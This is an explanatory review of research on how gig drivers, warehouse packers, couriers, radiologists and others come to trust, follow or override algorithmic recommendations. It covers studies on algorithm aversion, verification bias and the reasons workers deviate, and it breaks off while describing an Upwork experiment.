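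*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) reports an online study of automated driving in which trust tended to rise when people left the vehicle in control, and to stay level or fall when they took over. The cases where trust stayed level fit the assumption of Brar and colleagues, and those where it fell fit the 2025 model. But people may take over because their trust is already falling, so the pattern does not show that taking over reduces trust.

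### How a wrong belief can last

A worker can misjudge a system indefinitely even if they keep using it. de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, prove this for a person who supervises a machine over a long series of cases. The person must decide whether each case needs action, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. The person and the machine assess each case separately, and both make mistakes. The person does not know whether the machine is more accurate than they are, so they start with some probability that it is. They use that probability to combine the two assessments, and act if the case seems likely enough to need it.

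Two assumptions produce the result. First, because the stakes are high, the person always does what seems best for the case at hand and never follows the machine just to test it. Second, the person finds out whether the machine was right only in cases where they act, which *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls verification bias.

For example, suppose software advises a warehouse inspector which parcels to open and check for damage. The inspector knows the software is either good or poor, and that their own accuracy lies between the two. A good system flags 90% of damaged parcels and 10% of undamaged ones, while a poor system flags 70% and 20%. The system is good, and 100 out of 1,000 parcels are damaged.

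While following the system, the inspector opens 180 flagged parcels and finds damage in 90. A good system is 1.3 times as likely as a poor one to flag a damaged parcel, so each damaged parcel is weak evidence that the system is good. But a good system is only half as likely as a poor one to flag a sound parcel, so each of the 90 sound parcels is stronger evidence that the system is poor, and the inspector's confidence in it falls. Because nobody opened the parcels that the system passed, the inspector doesn't take into account that it correctly passed 810 sound ones, 90 more than a poor system would have.

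As confidence falls, the inspector relies more on their own judgement and opens some parcels that the system would have passed. Many are sound, so the inspector regains confidence in the system and starts to follow it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when few enough cases need action, a person's belief about a machine that is better than they are never settles. The person never ignores the machine entirely, but keeps going back to overriding it. With the figures in this example, that happens when less than about 23% of parcels have damage.

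The opposite mistake, trusting a poor system, can happen when many cases need action. Suppose the system is poor and 600 of the 1,000 parcels have damage. An inspector who follows it opens 500 parcels and finds damage in 420, which looks impressive, but never opens the 180 damaged parcels that the system missed. The inspector may become convinced that the system is good. A run of early mistakes could instead lead the inspector to reject the system permanently, which would be the correct decision.

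These errors arise because the person ignores the cases they did not check. In the appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan show that a person eventually learns the truth if they see the outcome of every case, or if they also draw the right conclusions from unchecked cases by comparing the machine's judgements with their own. They also find that giving enough extra weight to the machine's mistakes makes a person permanently reject a better machine, but prevents them from wrongly adopting a worse one.

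The paper contains proofs and no data, so it shows that such errors are possible but does not measure how common they are. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the authors' business school, points out that the paper explains frequent overrides without relying on algorithm aversion. A worker with no prejudice against algorithms may keep overriding a good one because of which results they see.

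An inspector who opens a parcel against the system's advice learns whether the advice was right, but a driver who overrides a suggestion sees only how their own choice turned out. A driver who distrusts the system therefore learns less about it. Plant operators are better off than either, because distrust leads them to learn more about the automation. Lee found that operators monitored automation more closely when they trusted it less, as did Muir and Moray.

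### What success and failure leave out

How a model defines success affects what its trust variable means. In Brar and colleagues' model, a suggestion succeeds if the driver gets a passenger, even one the driver would have found anyway. If suggestions and the driver's own choices both work 90% of the time, the model predicts high trust in an app that doesn't improve the driver's chances of finding a passenger. The model also counts a long empty drive that ends with a short fare as a full success.

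In these models, bad luck also reduces trust as much as bad advice does. A driver whose app sends them to the airport just as a flight is delayed loses as much trust as one whose app sends them to an empty street for no good reason. Luck averages out over hundreds of suggestions, but not over the first few. If an app's suggestions work 70% of the time, about one driver in six would have three or more failures in the first five. Real drivers may make allowances if they can see why a suggestion failed, but a model that only counts outcomes cannot represent that.

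The Beta model also leaves out purpose, one of the three bases of trust that Lee and See distinguish. Two drivers with the same record of successes could react differently to the next failure if one thinks the app serves drivers' interests and the other doesn't. The Beta model could give them different values of ε₀, but it would not explain the difference.

Evidence is also mixed on how the different bases of trust develop. Muir and Moray concluded that people first trust a machine on faith, and only later because of its dependability and predictability. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

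Finally, a single pair of totals cannot represent a worker who trusts a system in some situations and not in others. In the Friday and Tuesday example, the app's suggestions work 90% of the time on Fridays and 50% on Tuesdays, and the driver's own choices work 60% of the time. If failures count double and the driver lumps all suggestions together, trust settles at 0.54, which is below 0.60, so the driver overrides every suggestion. If the driver keeps a separate count for each period, trust settles at 0.82 for Fridays and 0.33 for Tuesdays, so the driver follows the app on Fridays and overrides it on Tuesdays. This is the best policy available, even though the driver still underestimates the app in both periods. With separate counts, though, each one grows more slowly, so early bad luck affects trust for longer.

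In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems. If drivers behave similarly, bad suggestions about where to wait might reduce their trust in everything the app recommends, but not in a competitor's app.

An evacuation simulation from November 2026 by Guo, Shen and colleagues represents differences between cases more directly. The probability that travellers follow a recommended route depends on how well earlier recommendations performed, how the route's predicted travel time compares with that of their default route, how well they know the recommended route and how congested it is. Travellers with the same experience of earlier recommendations can therefore accept a familiar detour and refuse an unfamiliar one.

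## What workers learn from their own experience and from peers

In the Beta model, each success raises trust and each failure lowers it. Two sets of experiments tested how people actually respond to an algorithm before and after seeing its results, and their findings at first seem to contradict each other. Field studies of drivers and grocery shoppers have since looked at what happens over days, weeks and months of use.

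### Before and after seeing an algorithm fail

In *Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran three experiments in a university laboratory and two online, with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers, reading the application details of past business students and predicting how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from the same details.

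The experimenters randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results, another made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions for ten more students or on the model's.

People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90% to 97% larger in another, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. But in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions had seen the model do better. Even these people chose it less often than participants who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment that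 difference could have been due to chance.

In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people with no experience of it and 2.5 among those who had seen only its results. Seeing their own errors lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.7 to 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern held when 354 other participants chose between the model and a stranger, so pride does not fully explain it.

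Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them a suggested figure, and let them revise their guess. Everyone saw the same figure, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the figure when it was attributed to an algorithm and 30% when it was attributed to people. Advice labelled as an algorithm's also had more influence when 215 participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when 286 predicted romantic attraction (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

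The two papers are compatible because none of Logg and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm's past results. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's results also preferred it or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared an algorithm with another person, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared it with the participant's own judgement. To test whether this mattered, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, without showing them any results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did so when the alternative was their own estimate.

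Dietvorst and colleagues repeated their airline experiment with 1,036 people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and again found that seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it. Logg and colleagues repeated only the condition without feedback in their airline experiment, so they did not test the effect of seeing errors. They also mention a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments after seeing it err.

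People can also prefer algorithmic advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some of 671 participants that an estimate came from an algorithm and was based on 314 people's guesses. They told the others that it came from one randomly chosen person. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright (a weight of 1) and averaged the single person's with their own (a weight of 0.5). They actually gave the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the ideal weight for it than for the person.

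For an employer, these results mean that new workers' willingness to follow a system is a poor predictor of whether they will still follow it after its first mistakes. The experiments do not show how long this effect lasts, since participants in the student task chose once for all ten predictions and received no further feedback. Workers, by contrast, can decide again with each recommendation. They may also be able to adjust a recommendation rather than only accept or reject it, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reported that this option makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm.

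### Gig drivers with a schedule tool

Chen and colleagues studied real scheduling decisions by 51 drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps, recruited in September 2023 in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston. Each driver told a scheduling tool when they were available and either how many hours they wanted to work or how much they wanted to earn. The tool recommended hours based on average past earnings for each hour of the week in the driver's city. Drivers used it on seven days within a two-week period and were free to ignore its recommendations.

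The experiment compared four displays. The first showed average expected earnings for each hour and for the whole week, and the second replaced the weekly total with daily totals. The third also gave each estimate a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth showed the same ranges but changed "it is estimated that you will earn" to a statement about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average.

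Drivers rated their trust on five-point scales before using the tool, after each day and at the end. Chen and colleagues counted drivers as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey.

| Display | Trust before use | Daily trust | Probability of continued reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimates, weekly total | 3.3 | 3.2 | 32% |
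| Single estimates, daily totals | 3.6 | 3.1 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.2 | 3.5 | 50% |
| Ranges, hedged wording | 3.4 | 2.8 | 59% |

The last two columns are statistical estimates for drivers who felt that they had earned less than the tool predicted.

Drivers who saw ranges began with more trust than those who saw single estimates, although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to reduce trust by drawing attention to possible errors. Hedged wording removed this initial difference. Reliance was higher with daily totals and with hedged ranges than with the first display, but trust was not. By the end of the study, trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

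These results are tentative because there were only about 13 drivers per display. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and the measure of reliance does not distinguish drivers who dropped out of the study from those who stopped using the tool. Distrustful drivers may also have left instead of giving low ratings, which would make trust look higher in the groups that lost the most people.

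The tool's apparent accuracy mattered too. On days when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted, their trust started about half a point higher. They were also 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool than equally trusting drivers who felt they had earned less. The trust rating did not significantly predict reliance once the analysis accounted for perceived accuracy.

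After disappointing days, trust also rose by 0.13 points a day, compared with 0.01 after days that met the estimate, so the gap closed within five days. Chen and colleagues suggest that satisfied drivers' trust had less room to rise because it was already higher. The same pattern could appear if disappointed drivers left.

Three of the seven drivers Chen and colleagues interviewed said that the first day or two had affected their willingness to follow the tool for the rest of the study. This is a concern because a day or two is a small sample of a driver's earnings.

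The drivers could compare their earnings with the estimate, but not with what they would have earned at other hours, so they were judging the accuracy of the estimate more than the quality of the recommendation. They would therefore come to trust a tool that recommended mediocre hours and predicted their earnings correctly more than one that recommended the best hours but slightly overestimated their earnings.

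### What drivers remember about a place

Drivers also know from experience where and when they have found passengers. Liu and colleagues studied the rollout of repositioning recommendations on the Asian ride-hailing platform, using task-level data and driver surveys. They found that drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their experience of that place at that time.

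This could be good judgement. A driver may know that weekday morning trips from a certain zone are short and poorly paid. The algorithm could send the driver there anyway to benefit passengers and other drivers, and the driver would be right to expect to earn little there.

A driver could also misjudge a zone after too few visits. Suppose drivers who go to a zone on Friday evenings find a passenger quickly 70% of the time. If 1,000 drivers each make four visits, about 84 will succeed once or not at all and will remember a good zone as a bad one. The platform can pool all 4,000 visits, so its estimate of the zone's success rate is much better than any one driver's.

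A low adherence rate looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know how much drivers with bad memories of a zone would earn by going there anyway, taking into account fares, empty driving and the time until the next passenger.

### Shoppers who stop needing the label

Grocery delivery workers can see much more about the options they turn down. *Learning on the Go* (Jiang and Sinchaisri, 2025) analysed observational data from an American delivery platform whose workers collect orders in shops and drive them to customers. The data cover about 1.27 million orders in New York City from November 2022 to October 2023, completed by 5,292 workers, of whom 1,131 were new to the platform. Workers see recommended orders in one tab and other orders in a second, with the pay, items, locations and delivery times for each, and can choose from either.

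For every order a shopper accepted, Jiang and Sinchaisri reconstructed which orders had been available in the previous hour. They then estimated how much a recommendation raised an order's chance of being chosen, after accounting for the order's other features. They made separate estimates for different stages of a shopper's experience, and compared shoppers who completed at least 129 orders during the year with those who completed fewer.

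Among shoppers who completed at least 129 orders, the platform's recommendation clearly made them more likely to choose an order during their first 53. From the 54th order onwards, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These shoppers had stopped giving weight to the recommendation, but they had not developed an aversion to recommended orders, which would have made them less likely to choose an order if the platform recommended it.

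One explanation is that shoppers had learned to recognise good orders without help. Slides by Sinchaisri and Jiang show that recommended orders paid more, contained more items and were more often bundled with another order, and that these differences changed little over time. A shopper who had noticed them could look for the same features in both tabs.

The most active shoppers kept accepting the platform's ready-made bundles of two orders, which a shopper must accept or decline as a whole. These bundles made up more than half of the orders they completed, and that share held steady as they gained experience. Jiang and Sinchaisri suggest that the benefit of a bundle is easier to see, whereas the benefit of a recommended order depends more on personal fit.

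Shoppers who went on to complete at least 129 orders gave recommendations more weight during orders 2 to 12 than those who stopped between 13 and 128. Recommendations may have helped newcomers succeed, or people who intended to stay may have paid more attention to them. Sinchaisri and Jiang also conclude that shoppers who relied more on the platform's suggestions at first improved the most. Part of their evidence is that shoppers who rose from the lowest to the highest productivity tier put together fewer bundles of their own than those who stayed in the lowest. However, the averages in the slides suggest that only one or two shoppers moved up that far.

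Liu and colleagues found that experience and good results from the algorithm made drivers more likely to adopt its recommendations, while the grocery shoppers followed recommendations less as they gained experience. The two groups may differ because experience helps shoppers compare the pay and distance of orders they can see on a screen, but it doesn't let drivers see the demand in a zone ten minutes away. The app therefore still has information that experienced drivers lack.

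### Better judgement or more confidence?

New shoppers' on-time rate rose over roughly their first 350 orders and then levelled off, and they also picked items faster with experience. But this does not show that they became better at deciding which recommendations to follow. A shopper could learn the layout of a shop and deliver more orders on time while choosing worse orders than the platform recommended. Assessing their choices would require comparing the results of the orders they took with those of the recommended orders they passed over.

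Habit could also limit what workers learn. The most active shoppers preferred familiar shops from the start, so they had more evidence about those shops and less about the alternatives. In a pilot for an online experiment, Sinchaisri and Jiang found that people tended to choose the first available task or one that looked easy, which they compare with earlier findings on how professionals such as radiologists order their work. With experience, workers can come to see such a habit as expertise even if it never improves their choices.

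In their largest experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues measured beliefs more directly by asking participants to estimate how well they and the model would rank the 50 states. One group had seen no predictions, while another had seen its own predictions, the model's predictions and the correct answers for ten states.

| | Estimate by people who had seen no predictions | Estimate by people who had seen both | Actual result |
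|---|---|---|---|
| States the model ranks exactly right | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States the participant ranks exactly right | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Participant's average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Experience made people more realistic about how often anyone gets a ranking exactly right. But it also made them overestimate the model's average error by a wider margin, while their estimates of their own error stayed accurate. People who had seen both the model's results and their own still expected the model to have the smaller average error, but they were less likely to bet on it than people who had seen neither.

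So feedback corrected one belief, worsened another and led to poorer choices. These participants had better feedback than most workers get, since they saw both options and the right answer every time.

Long experience in a job can have a similar effect. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. The professionals gave less weight to all advice, not just advice from algorithms, so this was not algorithm aversion in the strict sense. When the advice came from an algorithm, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals.

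That comparison of accuracy covers only three forecasts, and the advice was sometimes bad. The algorithm put the probability of sanctions over a cyberattack at 12%, and such sanctions followed just before the deadline, so a professional could have been right to ignore that figure. Over all three forecasts, though, the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the algorithm's advice. These experts relied on it too little. They may have known more about the subject, but they did not know when the algorithm's figure was better than theirs.

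### Learning from other workers

Liu and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when their peers' actions contradicted it. Drivers tended to imitate their peers' location choices, especially when uncertain, but less so if they were more experienced or had seen good results from the algorithm.

Copying other drivers can be sensible, since they may have noticed something. But it can also spread mistakes through an informational cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. Liu and colleagues cite a 1998 article on the subject by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

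Suppose drivers leave a stadium one at a time and can go north or south. One direction is better, and each driver has a hunch that is right 60% of the time. Drivers can see which way earlier drivers went but not how they fared. If the first two go north, a third driver whose hunch is south should still go north, because two hunches outweigh one. The same is true for every later driver. If the first two split, the next pair starts afresh.

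A pair both go the right way with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and both go the wrong way with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The crowd therefore goes the wrong way 16 ÷ (36 + 16), or 31%, of the time. If 101 drivers pooled their hunches and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. A late driver who sees 50 cars heading north may think that 50 people have judged north to be better, when the direction depended on only two drivers' hunches. The late driver may then dismiss a recommendation to go south that is based on much more information.

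Ride-hailing drivers also compete for passengers, and a platform that wants to spread them out will often recommend places where other drivers are not going. The recommendation will then conflict most visibly with what other drivers are doing when too many of them are in one place, which is when following it could help most.

Workers learn more from one another when they share results as well as choices. In the earlier example, 51% of new drivers give up on a good app within two suggestions because of early failures. If ten new drivers each try two suggestions and judge the app by all 20 results, the chance that they give up falls to 23%. But since they all draw the same conclusion, all ten abandon a good app when they are wrong.

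The calculation also assumes that the 20 results are independent. If all ten drivers try the app on the night of a cancelled concert, they have the same bad luck, and each learns little from the other nine. Results from different days and places would correct more errors. Asking a colleague what they earned after following a suggestion would also correct more errors than seeing where they parked, which shows only what they chose.

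## Finding out why workers deviate

A warehouse log may show that a packer used a larger box than the system recommended, but not why. The packer may have known that an item was bulkier than its listed size, or found the small box too fiddly to fill. They may always use a large box, or do so only when orders pile up. They may have worried that a supervisor would think less of a packer who always followed the system.

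Each reason for deviating calls for a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can do harm. If the items don't fit in the recommended box, a rule against changing boxes leaves the packer with a package that won't close. If the packer simply likes large boxes, remeasuring every item in the warehouse would waste money.

Asking workers why they deviated takes little effort and often gives good leads, but people may not know their reasons or may prefer not to admit them. A more reliable method is to change one possible cause at a time, for randomly chosen workers or cases, and see whether deviations fall. An analyst also has to allow for causes outside the task, such as a driver's bad memories of a zone or seeing other drivers go elsewhere.

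### Private information

Recommendations depend on recorded data, which is incomplete. According to *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026), from the technology site BGR, managers at Amazon's warehouses ignored software recommendations about staffing and asked their superiors to shut off the staffing controls. They thought the software lacked context because, for example, it didn't account for urgency and would pull workers away from areas that needed extra hands. The managers may be right, but a manager who simply dislikes losing staff could make the same complaint.

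The Alibaba packing study, *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, distinguishes two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer knows more than the algorithm. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, who discuss the study, add that the missing information can make the algorithm's solution impossible to carry out, so the packer has to deviate. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't follow the instruction exactly, dislikes doing so, or chooses not to.

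One sign of private information is that different workers deviate on the same cases. If 35 of the 40 packers who handle a model of kettle in a month change the box, the kettle's listed size is probably wrong or the kettle is awkward to pack. The cause more likely lies with the packers than with the items if five packers change the box for nearly everything they handle.

To find out whether the kettle's listed size is the problem, the warehouse can measure the kettle and correct any error. If packers then stop changing the box, they had information that the system lacked. If the listed size was already right, the kettle is probably just hard to pack.

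Another sign is that overrides produce better results than following the recommendation would have. An employer should check this separately for each worker with enough cases, because an average across all workers can hide the few whose overrides are worth keeping. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

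The remedy is to get the information into the system, for example by remeasuring items or letting managers mark an area as urgent. Some information arrives too late or is too hard to record, such as a driver's view of a crowd leaving a concert. In those cases, reducing overrides would make results worse.

### The effort of following a recommendation

Conventional packing algorithms are designed to make the best use of a box's volume. This saves cardboard, but a packer may have to fit many items into a tight space. Packers may not arrange items as instructed when there are many items or they have unusual shapes, according to Miller (2020) in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from the business school of one of the Alibaba researchers. Packers who deviated typically switched to a larger box, which took more time and material.

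The researchers designed an algorithm that uses machine learning to predict for which packages a packer is likely to switch to a larger box. For these "targeted packages", it recommends a larger box from the start.

The researchers tested the new algorithm in a field experiment at Alibaba from 27 August to 9 September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. They randomly assigned orders to either the new algorithm or the original one. Among targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%. These switching rates come from the published abstract. The version on Northwestern's Kellogg School website gives 30.1% and 24.5%, with the same change in packing time.

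Packing time is better evidence of improvement than the switching rate, because the rate can fall simply because the recommendation has moved closer to what packers were already doing. A packer who takes the large box regardless of the recommendation counts as deviating under the original algorithm and as adhering under the new one.

The two figures also suggest that the larger boxes did more than prevent switches. For every 100 targeted packages, the new algorithm prevented about six switches and saved the time it takes to pack 4.5 average packages. If the whole saving came from the prevented switches, each one would have saved almost 80% of the time needed to pack an average package. That is possible if packers fill a small box, give up and start again, but it is more likely that the larger boxes also helped packers who would otherwise have managed, with difficulty, to use the small one.

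The saving applies only to targeted packages. If one package in ten were a target, average packing time across the warehouse would fall by only about 0.45%. Larger boxes can also cost more. Miller reports that the savings from faster packing outweigh the cost of the extra material, and that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

The company can use this remedy without knowing exactly why packers deviate, because a larger box helps whether the items are bulkier than listed or just awkward to pack. But predicting a deviation does not explain it. If packers had switched to larger boxes purely out of habit, the same method would have learnt to predict the habit, and the company would have used more cardboard for little benefit.

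Effort was also the main complaint in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019), a field experiment with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Every week until the end of the season, an algorithm chose the products for each machine, then used that week's sales to update its estimates of demand. It was partly designed to experiment with different products, so workers who followed it had to change what the machines sold.

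In simulations, the algorithm could raise the company's revenue, but in the field it did not. The business school at HKUST in Hong Kong, which summarised the study, attributes this to workers not following the algorithm's advice on average (HKUST, 2023). Although the workers had incentives to increase sales, they said they didn't follow the advice mainly because of the extra work.

Kawaguchi also tested a version of the algorithm that used workers' own sales forecasts for new products as its starting estimates. This made workers somewhat more willing to follow the recommendations.

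Giving a forecast does not make restocking a machine easier, so the extra work probably wasn't the only obstacle. The forecasts may have improved the recommendations, or brought them closer to what workers would have stocked anyway, which would also mean fewer products to change. Or workers may have been more willing to follow advice they had helped to shape. To separate these explanations, a company could ask every worker for forecasts but use only those from a random half of workers, without telling them which half they were in. If adherence rose equally in both halves, being asked for a forecast would explain the increase.

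The workers who sold the most were more likely to ignore the original algorithm, but also more likely to follow the version that included their forecasts. This makes sense if good workers know things that a new algorithm hasn't learned yet. Kawaguchi likewise finds that workers with higher "regret" followed the advice more but responded less to the use of their forecasts. In such problems, regret usually means the revenue lost by not choosing the best products. Workers also followed the advice more where sales were volatile and where they had less delegated authority. The experiment did not vary these characteristics of workers and machines, so other differences among them could explain the results.

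When workers did adopt the recommendations, they avoided the machines with the most traffic. Busy machines may take more work to change, and workers may also be reluctant to risk a bad week at a machine that sells well. To test whether effort matters, a company could reduce the work without changing the advice, by loading the vans on randomly chosen routes with the recommended products already sorted by machine. If adherence rises on those routes, effort is part of the problem, and the company could sort the products for everyone or pay workers for the extra time.

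More generally, effort is a likely cause when workers deviate more often from recommendations that require more steps, even though those recommendations are just as good. The algorithm may then be optimising the wrong thing. For example, if a packing plan saves two cents of cardboard but adds ten cents of labour, packers who ignore it save the company money.

### Habit and task preference

Workers also deviate because they prefer to do some tasks before others. These deviations depend on which other tasks are available, and an analyst can use this pattern to identify the cause.

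*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analysed observational data on 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Each doctor had a queue of cases in a prescribed order but could read them in a different order. Doctors tended to bring forward cases they expected to finish quickly and cases similar to one another. They deviated from the prescribed order more often when the queue was longer or more varied, and as they gained experience.

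The system assigned cases to queues at random, so some doctors happened to have a quick case further down the queue, which gave them more reason to deviate. Ibanez and colleagues used these chance differences to separate the effect of deviating from the effect of having difficult cases. They found that deviations made doctors slower.

According to estimates in the paper's online appendix, a doctor with no prior experience in the data took about 9% longer to read a case out of order than to read the same kind of case in its turn. The increase was about 13% when the doctor picked the case they expected to finish fastest. Adjusting for differences between hospitals reduces these estimates to about 5% and 10%.

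Doctors read a case about 1% faster when it was similar to the previous one and came next in the queue. But when they deviated from the queue to read a similar case, they took about 7% longer than when such a case came up in its turn. Ibanez and colleagues attribute the difference to the time it takes to exercise discretion, which here would include looking through the queue and choosing a case. They also found no sign that past deviations made doctors faster later on.

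The remedy is for the system to group similar cases in advance, so that doctors benefit from repetition without having to search for those cases themselves. The data measure speed but not diagnostic accuracy, so some reordering may have helped patients. Deviating also slowed doctors less as they gained experience, which suggests that they became better at it, although on average it still slowed them down.

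Couriers in Shanghai similarly preferred quick tasks. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul analysed 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops, using six months of observational data from Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company. They didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they calculated the quickest order of stops themselves and recalculated it after each delivery.

Couriers went to the optimal next stop 47% of the time. They did so 65% of the time with two packages left, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random, and less than 30% of the time with 14 or more left. The rate hardly varied with the time of day or the courier's experience.

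To explain these choices, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul estimated how each feature of a stop affected its chance of being next. Distance mattered more than any other feature, including travel time. Their estimates imply that a stop about 730 metres away is as attractive as an optimal next stop 1,000 metres away, if it is also proportionally quicker to reach and otherwise similar. That distance rises to about 760 metres when many stops remain and falls to about 475 metres towards the end of the route.

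Couriers also preferred stops on the edge of the remaining delivery area, which were 48% more likely to be next than stops inside it. Delivering to the edge stops first shrinks the area left to cover. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul interpret the whole pattern as a preference for quick wins, with couriers avoiding a long drive now even if it would shorten the total route.

By the model's predictions, the order that couriers chose took 91% longer than the best order on average, and 54% longer for the median route. Couriers with little experience and those on longer routes lost the most time.

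Couriers who deviated took 98% longer on average than the model predicted for the routes they chose, with a median of 51%. If they had used private information about traffic to avoid congestion that the model missed, they should have finished faster than predicted. Comparing actual with predicted results is a useful check wherever a model can predict the result of the worker's own choice.

However, the figures probably overstate the loss. Only gaps of two hours or more between deliveries split a route, so a one-hour lunch break counts as slow travel. The best order is chosen using predicted times, and errors in those predictions will tend to make it look faster than it would be. The model also minimises travel time without accounting for when customers are at home.

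Because couriers avoid long drives early in the route, a company could recommend an order of stops with slightly more driving in total but no long early drive. If couriers followed this plan but ignored the shortest one, the new plan would save time in practice. The company could test this by assigning each plan to some of the routes and comparing the hours actually worked.

Workers may also prefer certain tasks because of the pay. *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*, in Radiology Business, describes a study of 115 radiologists who chose cases from a common pool. If pay makes some tasks more attractive, reordering the queue won't remove the reason to deviate, and the employer has to look at the payment scheme.

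Habit is harder to identify than task preference because it can persist after the original reason for it has gone. An employer can test for habit by interrupting it. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao and colleagues, describes a 2019 field experiment with workers who booked teachers for prospective customers and could normally use either an algorithm or a manual search. During the experiment, one group could only use the algorithm and another could only book manually. After such a trial, the employer can see which method workers choose when both are available again. Those who had avoided the algorithm out of habit may keep using it, while those with good reasons for booking manually should go back to that. Others may keep using the algorithm because they have seen its results, so the trial works best as a test of habit among workers who already knew how well the algorithm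 performed.

### Time pressure

Time pressure can raise or lower adherence, depending on whether following the recommendation is the fastest option. A cashier at a busy counter may accept whatever recommendation appears on the screen, while a courier who is running late may reject a recommendation to drive across the district.

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) studied pressure in a laboratory experiment with roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan. Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers over five rounds of five minutes each. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others. Their pay depended on how much the customer liked the joke and how quickly the customer received it, including the wait in line. In the high-load version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average.

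Some participants had no algorithm, while others could select the recommendation of a better or worse algorithm with a single click. Both a high load and a better algorithm made participants more willing to use the advice. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the better one recommended better jokes, and those with the worse one recommended slightly worse jokes.

Customers got through faster with an algorithm than without one only when the load was high and the algorithm was the better one. In the other conditions, participants spent time deliberating over whether to take the advice, even though they would have earned more by working faster. An adherence rate doesn't capture this delay, so an employer who wants to save time should also record how long workers take to accept a recommendation.

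Heavy workloads also give workers more experience. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the study, participants generally relied very little on the algorithm, and the effect of load grew over time because busier participants served more customers and received more feedback. To separate pressure from learning, an analyst could compare workers who have handled the same number of cases, rather than worked the same number of hours.

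In the Shanghai data, the evening rush had the opposite effect. Between 17:00 and 19:00, couriers gave more weight to distance and slightly less to whether a stop was optimal. The effect was modest, since overall adherence barely changed over the day. Laboratory participants could follow the advice with a click, but a courier might have to sit in traffic to follow the efficient route. Radiologists with longer queues read each case faster but also left the prescribed order more often.

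If time pressure affects a worker's decisions, the same worker will tend to treat similar recommendations differently at busy and quiet times. Busy periods may also bring different cases, so a better test varies the workload at random, for example by adding a colleague on randomly chosen shifts. More staff, or recommendations that take less time to carry out, may help if pressure makes workers override good recommendations. Workers who accept bad recommendations under pressure need time to check the cases where the system performs poorly. Keppler advises managers to decide whether the algorithm is mainly meant to improve speed or accuracy, since accepting recommendations quickly saves time but can lead to more errors.

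### How reliance looks to other people

A worker may follow fewer recommendations because someone is watching. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested this with a field experiment in July 2025 on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Almog hired 450 US freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as cat, clock and truck. After the worker chose a category, an AI system recommended one, and the worker could switch if the two differed. Workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

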